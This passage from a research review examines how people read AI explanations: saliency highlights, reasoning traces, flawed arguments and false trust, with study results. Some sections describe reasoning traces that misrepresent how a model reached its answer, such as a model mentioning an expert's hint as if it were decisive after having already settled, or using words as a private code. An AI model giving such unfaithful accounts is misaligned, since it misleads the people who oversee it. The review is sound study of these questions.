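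Jacovi and Goldberg therefore add a comparison with the label that the user expected. The user highlights words that they think support that label. If the model predicts that label from those words alone, the method searches for the fewest extra words that restore its original answer. In an automated version, they examined a news story about a software flaw in Siemens phones, which a model had classed as science and technology instead of business. The model would have chosen business from the body of the article alone. Adding any one of three fragments of the headline, "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users", changed its answer to science and technology. This is more useful to a developer than a highlight that is merely consistent with the label. But Jacovi and Goldberg give only examples and did not test whether readers take these highlights as evidence.

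A later method, from *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), instead makes the summary interpretation safe. Its selector reveals features over several rounds, bases each choice only on the values already revealed, and cannot take a choice back. The paper proves that this selector cannot encode the label or any hidden feature, since it never had access to them. In the film review, the selector would have to reveal "Iran" before it could use that word to make later choices.

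### Misreading a highlight that hides nothing

People can misread highlights even when there is no hidden decision. In the main experiment of *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022), 50 people each saw 150 short sentences from reviews. Each word was shaded red, with darker shades supposedly meaning that the word was more important to a model. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. The shades were actually random, so the researchers could separate the effect of the shading from everything else about the word.

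Shade had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But participants also gave higher ratings to longer words, up to about eight letters, and to words in shorter sentences. They rated strongly positive or negative words higher too, which suggests they were partly judging what would have mattered to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3, explaining that they were unsure why it would be important.

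The effect of word length appeared again in a study of 25 German speakers and in another that used importance scores calculated from a real model. It disappeared when the researchers replaced the shading with bar charts, probably because shading gives a longer word a larger patch of colour. A follow-up study, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), found that the marking of neighbouring words also changes how important a word seems.

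The display causes some of this error, and the reader's assumptions cause the rest. A bar chart will not persuade a reader who thinks that a full stop cannot matter. That doubt is sensible if the highlighting method is unreliable. If the highlight is faithful, the reader is ignoring accurate information about the model. The tests by Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that punctuation sometimes does carry information about the label.

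### Reasoning traces as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that a reasoning trace should be read as state, meaning the information that a computation stores so that it can continue. They think it is wrong to treat each sentence as a thought that led to the next, although this reading comes naturally because the trace looks like someone thinking aloud.

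A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. If S₀ is the user's input and M is the model, each step adds one token to the end of the sequence:

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

Between steps, the model keeps only information it could recompute from the text so far. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses their memory every ten seconds and can add only one word each time. That person would write down whatever they needed to continue, perhaps in a private shorthand, and would do much of the work in their head. A visitor who read the whiteboard as an account of the person's thinking could easily misunderstand how they were solving the problem.

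Their main example is a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on all the earlier ones. The last of these, for instance, is

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

The program writes down each number and uses the list to calculate the next. It needs all the earlier numbers to reach 42, but the list shows none of the multiplication, and someone who did not know the rule could only guess it. The program would work just as well if it added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 when it read them back. The list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and anyone who assumed these were the numbers used in the calculation would be mistaken.

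Readers of a trace may therefore wrongly assume that it contains all the reasoning, or that its words serve the same function for the model as they do for people. For example, a model might write "I need to reconsider this approach" without reconsidering anything.

The Catalan example shows only that language models could use ordinary words as a private code. Nobody has shown that they generally do. Levy and colleagues suggest that they might not, because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, which may lead them to use words in roughly their usual sense.

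*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It examines the comments that reasoning models make about their own earlier steps in maths and science problems. Steps were correct 78.1% of the time when the comment was favourable, 66.2% when it was uncertain and 45.6% when it was negative. Another language model judged which steps were correct, so the figures are approximate. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if "I am not sure" were an arbitrary code. A reader who takes such comments at face value will learn something true about the quality of the steps, though not necessarily about how the model uses them.

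### Guessing which sentence mattered

Three of the researchers behind *State over Tokens* had already tested whether people can tell how a model uses its trace. The experiment in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* works by deleting sentences. The researchers chose a target sentence sₜ in a trace, removed one earlier sentence s_c, and had the model write the target again with everything else unchanged. They counted the target as depending on the deleted sentence if

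M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁ … sₜ₋₁ without s_c)

Here q is the question, M gives the next sentence the model writes, and ≉ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The researchers never deleted the sentence immediately before the target, because the model would have written that sentence again. They set the model to always choose the most probable token, so that random variation could not change the result. A second language model scored how similar the old and new sentences were, and the researchers discarded borderline cases.

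The study turned reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 primary-school maths problems into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target if deleted, and participants had to identify it. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin after that deletion.

One problem asked how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model would instead have begun, "So first, maybe I should find". The earlier sentence that restates the problem's numbers, including the 60 metres, is an obvious but incorrect choice.

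The 80 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree and spoke English as their first language. On average they got 29.0% of the questions right, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48% and the worst 12%. People with a background in science or technology did no better than others, and neither did people who used AI often or already knew about reasoning traces. Participants spent an average of 52 seconds on each question, and those who spent longer on a question were no more likely to get it right.

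They did tend to agree with each other. On half of the questions, at least 50% of them chose the same answer. Most of these majority answers were wrong. The abstract gives their accuracy as 42%, and the body of the paper gives it as 40%.

Participants were right 37.8% of the time on traces from DeepSeek-R1 but only 20.9% of the time on traces from Qwen3. Guessing would give a score of about 25%, so the lower score on Qwen3 suggests that participants were following a rule that led them to the wrong sentence. They may have been choosing sentences with numbers over sentences that looked like filler. But there were only about 25 questions for each model, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference between the models.

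### What the deletion test measures

The researchers conclude that people form an account of the reasoning that does not match how the model works. Some questions in the paper's appendix suggest a more modest explanation: deleting a sentence can change the order or style of a trace without changing its logic.

In one problem, Carla is downloading a file when her computer restarts, and she has to begin again. The target sentence asked whether she loses all her progress. The correct answer for which earlier sentence it depended on was "First, let me break down the problem into parts." When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model's next sentence was "Let me break it down step by step." The model had replaced the missing sentence with a very similar one, and might have asked about Carla's progress later. The test counts this as a dependency because it compares only the next sentence.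 The researchers had excluded the sentence just before the target to avoid this kind of repetition, but it can evidently happen with earlier sentences too.

In another problem, about buying 16 glasses at a discount, the model reached the right total of $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" That question depended on the first sentence in the trace, "Okay, let's see." Most participants instead chose a calculation of the discounted price. Without that opening, the model goes straight to its conclusion. The effect is real, but readers are unlikely to guess it. A casual opening may make casual self-questioning more likely later on. The opening affects whether the model pauses to check, but not the price of the glasses.

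The test also fails to detect the importance of information that appears twice. In a problem about sheep, the target sentence used the fact that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, and most participants chose the sentence that first stated it. The model needed this fact, but their answer was wrong because the trace repeated it just before the target, so the model could do without the first mention. A careful reader could have avoided this mistake by noticing the repetition. In the sprint problem, too, the model could still find the 60 metres in the question.

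If the model always chooses the most probable token and two continuations are almost equally likely, a tiny change in their probabilities is enough to swap one for the other. The test then records a different sentence, even though the deletion hardly affected the model.

The researchers also chose easy problems so that participants could follow the mathematics, and both models solved all of them. A model can reach the right answer to an easy problem in many ways, so a deletion is more likely to alter the wording than the solution. Harder problems, in which the model needs an earlier result, might give readers more clues. The researchers expect the gap to persist in other domains but have not tested this.

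The experiment is good evidence that people cannot predict the effect of deleting a sentence from a trace, which is a problem for anyone using a trace to work out why the model wrote a particular sentence. The experiment is weaker evidence that people misunderstand the solution. Someone who sees that James runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres understands why that is the answer, but could still get every question wrong. Extra time did not help, so the low scores probably have more to do with the traces and the definition of dependency than with carelessness.

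### Readers who agree with each other

Traces clearly have a structure that careful readers can find, so their text is not simply confusing. For *ReasoningFlow*, four of the researchers marked which steps in 31 traces followed from, checked or contradicted which others, with two people working separately on each trace. Their agreement about these links was 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. They had helped to design the labels, so other readers would probably agree less.

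Lee and colleagues then compared this kind of structure with a measure of causal influence. They hid one step from the model and recorded how much the probabilities of the words in a later step changed. They used QwQ-32B's traces on competition maths problems, and a language model had marked the links between the steps in these traces. The influence scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than assuming that each step connects to the steps nearest to it.

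A reader can correctly identify the logical structure of a trace and still be wrong about which steps influenced the model. This mismatch might mean that the model does not follow the logic of its own text, or that the measure of influence is poor. Lee and colleagues cite earlier findings that distance between steps adds a lot of noise, and the automatic labelling of links was also imperfect.

A reader who finds a mistake in a trace can use the trace's logical structure to check whether the final answer depends on it. Lee and colleagues found that 79.6% of the erroneous steps in reasoning models' traces had no link to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning. Only 14.4% led to a wrong final answer. A reader who rejects an answer as soon as they spot an error may therefore be misreading an accurate record of reasoning that the model abandoned.

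### Important steps that look ordinary

Du and colleagues measure a step's importance by the advantage described earlier, Q − V, which is how much the step changes the model's chance of reaching its original answer. Steps that look alike can have very different advantages, as with the two self-checks in the geometry problem, only one of which uncovered a sign error. The measure doesn't require deleting steps, and it avoids some of the deletion test's problems because a change in wording or order counts only if it affects the final answer.

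The researchers reran the model 50 times from each point in a trace and called a step consequential if it very probably changed the chance of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such steps were rare, making up fewer than 2% of steps in the traces used for the main test, which came from a small model with its extended reasoning mode switched off.

They then tested whether other language models could find these steps by reading. Each reader received the question, the correct answer, the full response and the step in question. Without special training, the best reader achieved only about a ninth of the maximum score that the noise in the measurements allowed. The researchers also trained models for the task, using steps whose importance they had already measured.

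The trained readers were much better at identifying consequential steps from the text when a response ended in a wrong answer. In those responses, 55% to 60% of the steps that a reader ranked in the top 0.5% for importance were consequential, close to the limit set by measurement noise. For responses that ended in a correct answer, the figure was only 8% to 16%, against a limit of about 72%.

Du and colleagues warn that this contrast may be partly spurious, because the model often produced a wrong answer suddenly at the end of its response, and a sentence that announces an answer is easy to recognise. The contrast also depends on the definition of importance. When they measured how much each step changed the probability of reaching the correct answer, instead of the model's original answer, the trained readers did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones, relative to chance.

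All of these readers were models, and people might perform differently. A mathematician might recognise that finding a sign error was a turning point when a language model would not, or might do worse than a model trained on thousands of examples. Still, the readers that failed on correct responses had seen the whole response and had been trained on the task. This suggests that the problem lies mainly in the text, which may contain little information about which steps changed the outcome.

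The other steps can still be useful. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a long logical expression. The model has to work out each part to get the answer, but if it does this reliably, no single step changes its chance of success, so every step has an advantage of zero. A reader who calls one of these steps important is right that the answer depends on it, but wrong if "important" means having a high advantage. Researchers therefore need to specify which kind of importance readers were supposed to find before deciding that those readers misunderstood a trace.

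One experiment by Du and colleagues shows how a trace can mislead readers about when a model settled on its answer. They gave a small reasoning model 100 online posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly. Most people who voted on the posts thought they had. One version of the prompt added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong. Without this sentence, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step. With it, only 15% did, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time.

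In one of these traces, the model goes back and forth over whether an insult to a colleague was justified, considering the author's intentions and the colleague's distress. Near the end, it mentions the expert's view and concludes that the author was not in the wrong. Because the trace mentions this hint, it would pass the most common test of faithfulness. A reader would probably think the expert's opinion had settled a difficult question at the last moment. But when the researchers reran the model from different points in the trace, it reached the same conclusion almost every time, even from the beginning.

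## When the reasoning is flawed: whether people notice, and what happens to trust

A common argument for showing people a model's reasoning is that it protects them. If the reasoning is bad, the reader will see that and won't rely on the answer, as when doctors caught the asthma rule. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The explanation shows the flaw.
2. The reader inspects the explanation.
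3. The reader recognises the flaw as a flaw.
4. The reader then relies on the model less.

All four steps have to succeed, so modest failure rates compound. If each step succeeded 80% of the time when the earlier ones had, the explanation would protect the reader in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of cases. The 80% is invented, but researchers have tested each step.

### Whether the explanation shows the flaw

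Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, deliberately built defective image classifiers and checked which defects appeared in heat-maps. They trained one classifier on pictures in which every bird had sky behind it and every dog had bamboo forest. It learned to use the background and could sort pictures of empty sky and empty forest with 97% accuracy. The heat-maps correctly highlighted the background.

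Other defects did not show up in the heat-maps. The researchers trained another classifier after swapping the labels on 10% of its training pictures. Its heat-maps for the mislabelled pictures looked much like those from a classifier that had learned the right labels. Some heat-map methods also produced nearly the same map after the researchers replaced the weights in a network's upper layers with random numbers. Those maps were not faithful to the upper layers, so they could not have revealed a fault there.

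A follow-up paper, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), looked at flaws that users have no reason to suspect. In one test, the researchers added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a model to estimate bone maturity. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the model had placed in other age groups. They counted the model as defective only if this changed its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time.

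When an X-ray had a tag, the heat-maps usually highlighted it. But an engineer who looked only at X-rays without tags could not have learned of the problem from the maps. A heat-map explains one output, so it can be accurate for that output and still not show a flaw that affects others. The maps also tended to highlight the tag for models that did not rely on it, which would have misled an engineer into seeing a problem that wasn't there. When the researchers used a blurred background instead of the tag, the maps did not reliably reveal the problem even to someone who knew what to look for.

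The same researchers tested a method called TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. It detected reliance on the tag only when someone thought to test for tags, and it did not detect reliance on the blur.

The first premise therefore holds for only some flaws. It is even weaker for reasoning traces, which often don't mention a hint that changed the answer.

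### Whether the reader inspects it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the four property-price experiments mentioned earlier in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. Across them, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's weights, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the display.

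These weights were a completely faithful explanation, and the flaw was visible in them. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. The researchers made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to its predicted price.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who had a model guessed what it would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's weights corrected the inflated price less than people who saw only its predictions. The result was the same with 750 new participants when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical US levels.

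The third experiment found no such difference. Its 1,000 participants priced every apartment before they heard about the model, so they may already have noticed which ones were odd. To test this, the researchers ran a fourth experiment with 800 people and warned half of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who weren't warned, those who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who didn't, as before, but there was no significant difference among people who were warned.

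The researchers think that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one already has in mind. People who understood the model well would have guessed that it would predict a high price, and might then have stuck to that figure. But the difference remained in the fourth experiment, which didn't ask for guesses, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. The effect of the warning is also hard to interpret, because the warning drew people's attention to the apartment and told them it was unusual. It may therefore have helped them recognise the problem as well as notice it.

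The result comes from one kind of model, lay participants and very few unusual apartments. It is still some of the best evidence against the protective argument, because the explanation was faithful, simple and fully visible, yet people did worse with it in three of four experiments.

People often say they inspect explanations. When Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 participants in *Seeing the Reasoning* how a model's written reasoning had affected them, many described checking its steps to decide whether to trust the answer. The researchers showed the reasoning to some participants with the answer, to others after a short delay, and to the rest only if they clicked a button. These differences had no significant effect on trust or on how often people accepted the answer, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

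### Whether the reader recognises the flaw

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people recognise three kinds of flaw in a model's reasoning. Each of 800 participants saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's step-by-step argument about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers began with sound arguments and edited some of them. An omission removed a step the verdict needed, a contradiction reversed a claim made elsewhere in the argument, and a hallucination added a detail missing from both the picture and the description. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system to make similar judgements.

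| Argument | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two thirds of people noticed contradictions and hallucinations. Fewer than 40% noticed omissions, and some of them were probably right by luck, since 15.5% of people also reported errors in sound arguments. People may notice all three less often in everyday use, because being asked whether there is an error prompts them to look for one.

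Park and colleagues suggest that some participants who missed omissions may not have made a mistake. People often leave out obvious premises, and these participants may have filled in the missing step without thinking of it as an error. But omissions were also the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning that the researchers examined from six models, so readers who fill in gaps automatically will often be supplying steps the model left out.

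The wording also affected how often participants reported errors. They did so in 50.4% of arguments that used hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", and in 40.5% of those that used phrases such as "definitely" and "without doubt".

Half of the arguments ended in the verdict that the people who labelled the scenarios had given, and half in the opposite one. This had a large effect on how many errors participants reported:

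| Argument | Reported an error when the verdict matched the label | Reported an error when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

When the verdict was the opposite of the label, participants caught more of the real errors but also reported many more errors in sound arguments. Compared with a sound argument, a contradiction raised the rate at which participants reported an error by 51 points when the verdict matched the label and by 55 points when it didn't. An omission raised the rate by 27 and 21 points, respectively. People seem to have become readier to call an argument flawed when they disliked its conclusion, but not much better at telling flawed arguments from sound ones.

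Adebayo and colleagues found in 2022 that explanations made people less sure of a defective model, but that most did not reject it unless they already knew what might be wrong. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers for use. They told only some of the participants which irrelevant features a classifier might be using. On a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), people who saw no explanation gave defective classifiers a median rating of 4. People who saw an explanation but had no warning gave a median of 3, whichever type of explanation it was. The median fell to 2 only among people who had both a warning and TCAV, the method that tests for a chosen concept.

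Park and colleagues found something similar when they gave the task to AI models. When told only to look for errors, a model caught 31% of the omissions. Describing the three types of flaw in the prompt raised this to 79%, while false alarms stayed at 20% of sound arguments. When told to look specifically for omissions, the model caught 90% of them but also raised false alarms on half of the sound arguments.

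The layout of the reasoning may also matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people compare six formats. The researchers took problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge that a model had answered correctly in every format, and planted one error in each of 42 traces. Each participant saw one problem in all six formats, some with errors and some without, and tried to find any faulty step.

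| Format | Participants' overall favourite | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Step-by-step reasoning chosen by majority vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
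| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plans were the most popular format, but participants located only 57.1% of the errors in them, compared with 95.5% in plain step-by-step reasoning. The largest group of participants said errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems, but that format had the most false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are a poor guide to which format helps them check reasoning.

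The mismatch is less clear than this suggests. Plans beat plain reasoning as the overall favourite by only 13 votes to 11. People who thought smaller problems made errors easy to locate were largely right, since they found 90.5% of them. The false-alarm rates come from very few judgements. A rate of 7.7% would fit 2 false alarms out of 26, and 20.8% would fit 5 out of 24. Participants also saw the same problem six times, which may have made the task easier because they could compare a faulty version with a correct one. The big differences in locating errors are harder to dismiss, but they need to be replicated with more people.

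### Whether the reader then relies less

Noticing a flaw usually reduces trust, though often by less than expected. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sold animal classifiers. They saw pictures, the classifier's predictions and one of three types of heat map, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale. The median ratings with the three types of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on the background.

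Most participants said that the heat-maps for the second classifier did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it, so the researchers describe them as uncertain. That may slightly understate the heat-maps' effect, since the median rating fell by two points with two of the three types. Participants were much more certain about classifiers with other defects, such as training on wrong labels. They mostly gave the wrong predictions as their reason, and these persuaded them more than visibly flawed reasoning did.

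The results from Park and colleagues support the fourth premise less strongly than they first appear to. Among people who read a flawed argument, average trust was 1.99 for those who reported an error and 3.12 for those who did not, which is close to the 3.23 for sound arguments. But the researchers could not assign people to notice an error. People who disagreed with the verdict were more likely to report an error and less likely to trust the system, so disagreement may explain much of the gap.

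Trust depended less on the quality of the reasoning than on the verdict. Sound arguments for a verdict that matched the label got an average trust rating of 4.45. Adding a contradiction lowered the rating to 3.10, while sound arguments for the opposite verdict got 1.97. People therefore trusted a system more when it contradicted itself while arguing for a conclusion they tended to share than when it argued soundly for one they tended to reject.

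Sun and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. They changed the reasoning but kept the answer the same. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model correctly answered that it is not. The sound version of its reasoning placed Miami in Florida. The flawed version first placed it in California, then placed it on the Atlantic and reached the same conclusion. Each participant answered six such questions, three of them with flawed reasoning.

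People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. Several said they became wary when the reasoning didn't match the answer. So people respond to the quality of reasoning even when the answer gives them no cause for doubt.

The effect was small, however, and adding a single sentence about the model's confidence had a larger one. People accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended with a statement that the model was confident, and 84% when it ended with a statement of doubt. The researchers had added these statements regardless of whether the reasoning was sound.

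### Measuring false trust

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people reject wrong answers. They define false trust as the share of the answers a user accepts that are in fact wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) ÷ (all answers accepted)

The participants, all high-school graduates, judged DeepSeek R1's answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but usually could not solve the problem themselves. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

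One of the five groups of 25 people saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, a separately written argument that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer. The last column of the table is the product of the first two.

| What participants saw | Answers accepted | False trust | Wrong answers accepted per 100 answers |
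|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 57.3% | 47.3% | 27.1 |
| Reasoning trace | 64.5% | 41.9% | 27.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 43.6% | 25.5 |
| Argument for the answer | 66.0% | 43.9% | 29.0 |
| Two-sided explanation | 57.3% | 40.9% | 23.4 |

People who saw reasoning traces accepted 64.5 of every 100 answers, and 41.9% of the answers they accepted were wrong. They therefore accepted about 27 wrong answers and 37.5 right ones. Since 50 of every 100 answers were wrong, they accepted more than half of the wrong answers they saw.

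Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments lead people to accept answers whether or not they are right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell the difference. Their own figures do not fully support this. False trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. People who saw traces accepted 54.0% of wrong answers and 75.0% of right ones, compared with 54.2% and 60.4% for people who saw only answers. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, false trust was 43.9% with a trace, 45.9% with a two-sided explanation and 54.3% with neither. The researchers attribute the high figure for answers alone to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. That is plausible, but an explanation should be most useful when people know little about the subject.

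The one-sided argument fits their description better. It raised acceptance of right answers to 74.0% and of wrong answers to 58.0%. People also rated it helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer more often than any other explanation, although a different model had written it without access to the trace. They rated it helpful 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace itself.

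People accepted the smallest share of wrong answers, 46.9%, when they saw the two-sided explanation. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so chance could easily produce a seven-point difference between two groups. The study therefore gives only weak evidence that two-sided explanations work better than no explanation. Two-sided explanations are also not a record of the model's reasoning. In one example, the arguments against a correct answer were mistakes that someone could make in the calculation, but the model had made none of them. If this format helps, it may be because it prompts people to look for errors.

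The size of the false-trust figures depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model is right with probability A, and people accept a share c of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones, then

false trust = (1 − A)w ÷ [(1 − A)w + Ac]

The model was right half the time, and people who saw traces accepted 75% of its right answers and 54% of its wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was therefore 0.27 ÷ 0.645, or 41.9%. If the same people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from a model that was right 90% of the time, false trust would fall to 0.054 ÷ 0.729, or about 7%, even though they would be no better at spotting errors. The study's figures are useful for comparing explanations, but not for estimating how often chatbot users are misled.

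### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Park, Lim and Sun and their colleagues themselves planted the errors in their experiments, so the experiments test how people read flawed text, but not how people read a faithful record of a flaw in a model's own reasoning. Lim and colleagues say explicitly that they don't treat their traces as faithful records.

Planting errors lets researchers know exactly where each one is and compare the same text with and without it. But planted errors differ from real ones in ways that could affect the results. An editor changes one step in an otherwise correct argument, whereas a model's mistake may carry through all the later steps. That could make the mistake easier to notice, because it affects more of the text, or harder, because the later steps agree with it.

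A planted error may also have nothing to do with the answer. In the moral scenarios, the researchers fixed the verdict before they edited the argument, so the error did not cause the verdict. A participant who ignored the error and judged the verdict directly was not necessarily making a mistake. Real traces also contain harmless errors, such as those in lines of reasoning the model later abandons, but readers of a real trace may be able to find the step that caused a wrong answer.

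The older experiments do better on this point. The apartment model did overprice bathrooms, and its weights showed exactly how. The researchers also confirmed that the classifier had learned to rely on backgrounds. But people in those experiments were reading weights or heat-maps rather than long written arguments.

The false trust study used real traces and the model's own wrong answers, but it did not check whether the traces were faithful or whether they contained a visible error. A participant who accepted a wrong answer may have missed a mistake in the trace, or the trace may have had no visible mistake. None of these studies gave people a long written trace that researchers had confirmed to be a faithful record of a model's flawed reasoning, so it is still unknown how well people would notice the flaws in one.

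### A right answer reached by flawed reasoning

A reader who spots the error about California in the Miami example should still accept that Miami is not on the West Coast, because they know it is true, but they have good reason to trust the model less on the next question. A study that counts every accepted answer as a failure to notice the flaw will therefore underestimate how often participants notice flaws.

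If the other questions in Sun and colleagues' study were like the Miami one, the fall in acceptance from 94% to 86% means that flawed reasoning led people to reject more correct answers. It was reasonable for people to trust the model less, but some of them seem to have rejected answers they should have accepted as a result.

Participants in the moral study came closer to the sensible response. When the verdict matched the label, adding a contradiction lowered average agreement from 5.86 to 4.62, still above the midpoint of the scale. Trust in the system's future judgements fell from 4.45 to 3.10, below the midpoint. On average, people still agreed with a verdict they could assess for themselves but doubted the system that produced it.

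One of Park and colleagues' measures combines missed errors with high reliance, and 27.5% of the responses to arguments with omissions showed both. But reliance counts as high if a person either trusts the system or agrees with the verdict, so someone who agreed for good reasons of their own would count as relying too much.

A reader who cannot judge the answer independently has a harder decision, because a flawed argument gives them no reason to believe its conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. How far their confidence should fall depends on how often the model reaches right answers by bad reasoning. If a model gives 80 right answers out of 100, and its reasoning has a visible flaw for 20 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, then an answer with a visible flaw is right 20 times out of 35, or 57% of the time. A reader who sees a flaw should lower their confidence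 from 80% to 57% and check the answer if it matters, but should not assume it is false.

To respond well to a flaw, a reader has to recognise it and also work out which predictions it affects. The apartment model had a crude rule about bathrooms, but it priced ordinary apartments more accurately than participants did on their own, and people who had the model did better than people who did not. Someone who saw the weight of $350,000 per bathroom and stopped using the model would have priced most apartments less accurately. The best response was to follow the model in general and override it when an apartment had more bathrooms than bedrooms.

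## When the reasoning is sound but intricate: the cost of following it

A reader who works through a model's sound reasoning will find nothing to object to, but doing so may take an hour, or require a skill the reader lacks. Many readers will then have to accept or reject the answer without checking it. Whether that is a mistake depends largely on how much time or skill checking would have required.

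### Measuring intricacy

Two studies from 2019 measured how much effort it takes to follow a model's steps. They predate the long reasoning traces of current models and are now mostly of historical interest, but their material was simple enough that the researchers could count exactly what a reader had to do.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, counted the operations (comparisons, sums and look-ups) that three kinds of model perform on one input. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions. Logistic regression multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network does several such sums and feeds the results into further sums. In one of their decision trees, an input that reached its answer after five levels took 17 operations, and one that reached it after ten took 32.

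The researchers asked 1,000 people to carry out the models' calculations themselves and analysed the responses of the 930 who passed a simple arithmetic check and said they had tried. Participants first worked out a model's output for one input, then had to say what it would be after a small change to the input, without space to redo the whole calculation. The data were simple enough for every kind of model to classify perfectly, so the difficulty came from following the models rather than from flaws in them.

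| Model | Worked out the output correctly | Correct after the input changed | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so people who had just worked through a neural network could not reliably say what a small change would do to it. People took longer as the number of operations grew for all three models, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. But accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for decision trees. Slack and colleagues suggest that the other two models varied too little in their number of operations, and that some people never understood the calculation. They also suspect that people struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only the neural networks were that large, though, so the difficulty may have come from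 the form of the model rather than its size.

A long chain of easy steps can be hard to follow because the chance of making a mistake grows with each step. If a reader gets each step right 99% of the time, they will complete 17 steps without a mistake 84% of the time, 32 steps 72% of the time, and 100 steps only 37% of the time. The 99% figure is invented, and real readers can notice and correct their mistakes.

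Some operations are more demanding than others, however. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared different sources of difficulty. They wrote sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited various fictional aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One rule might be that an alien wants dairy if it is grumpy and the weather is rainy. Participants used the rules to choose a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether a change in circumstances would affect it.

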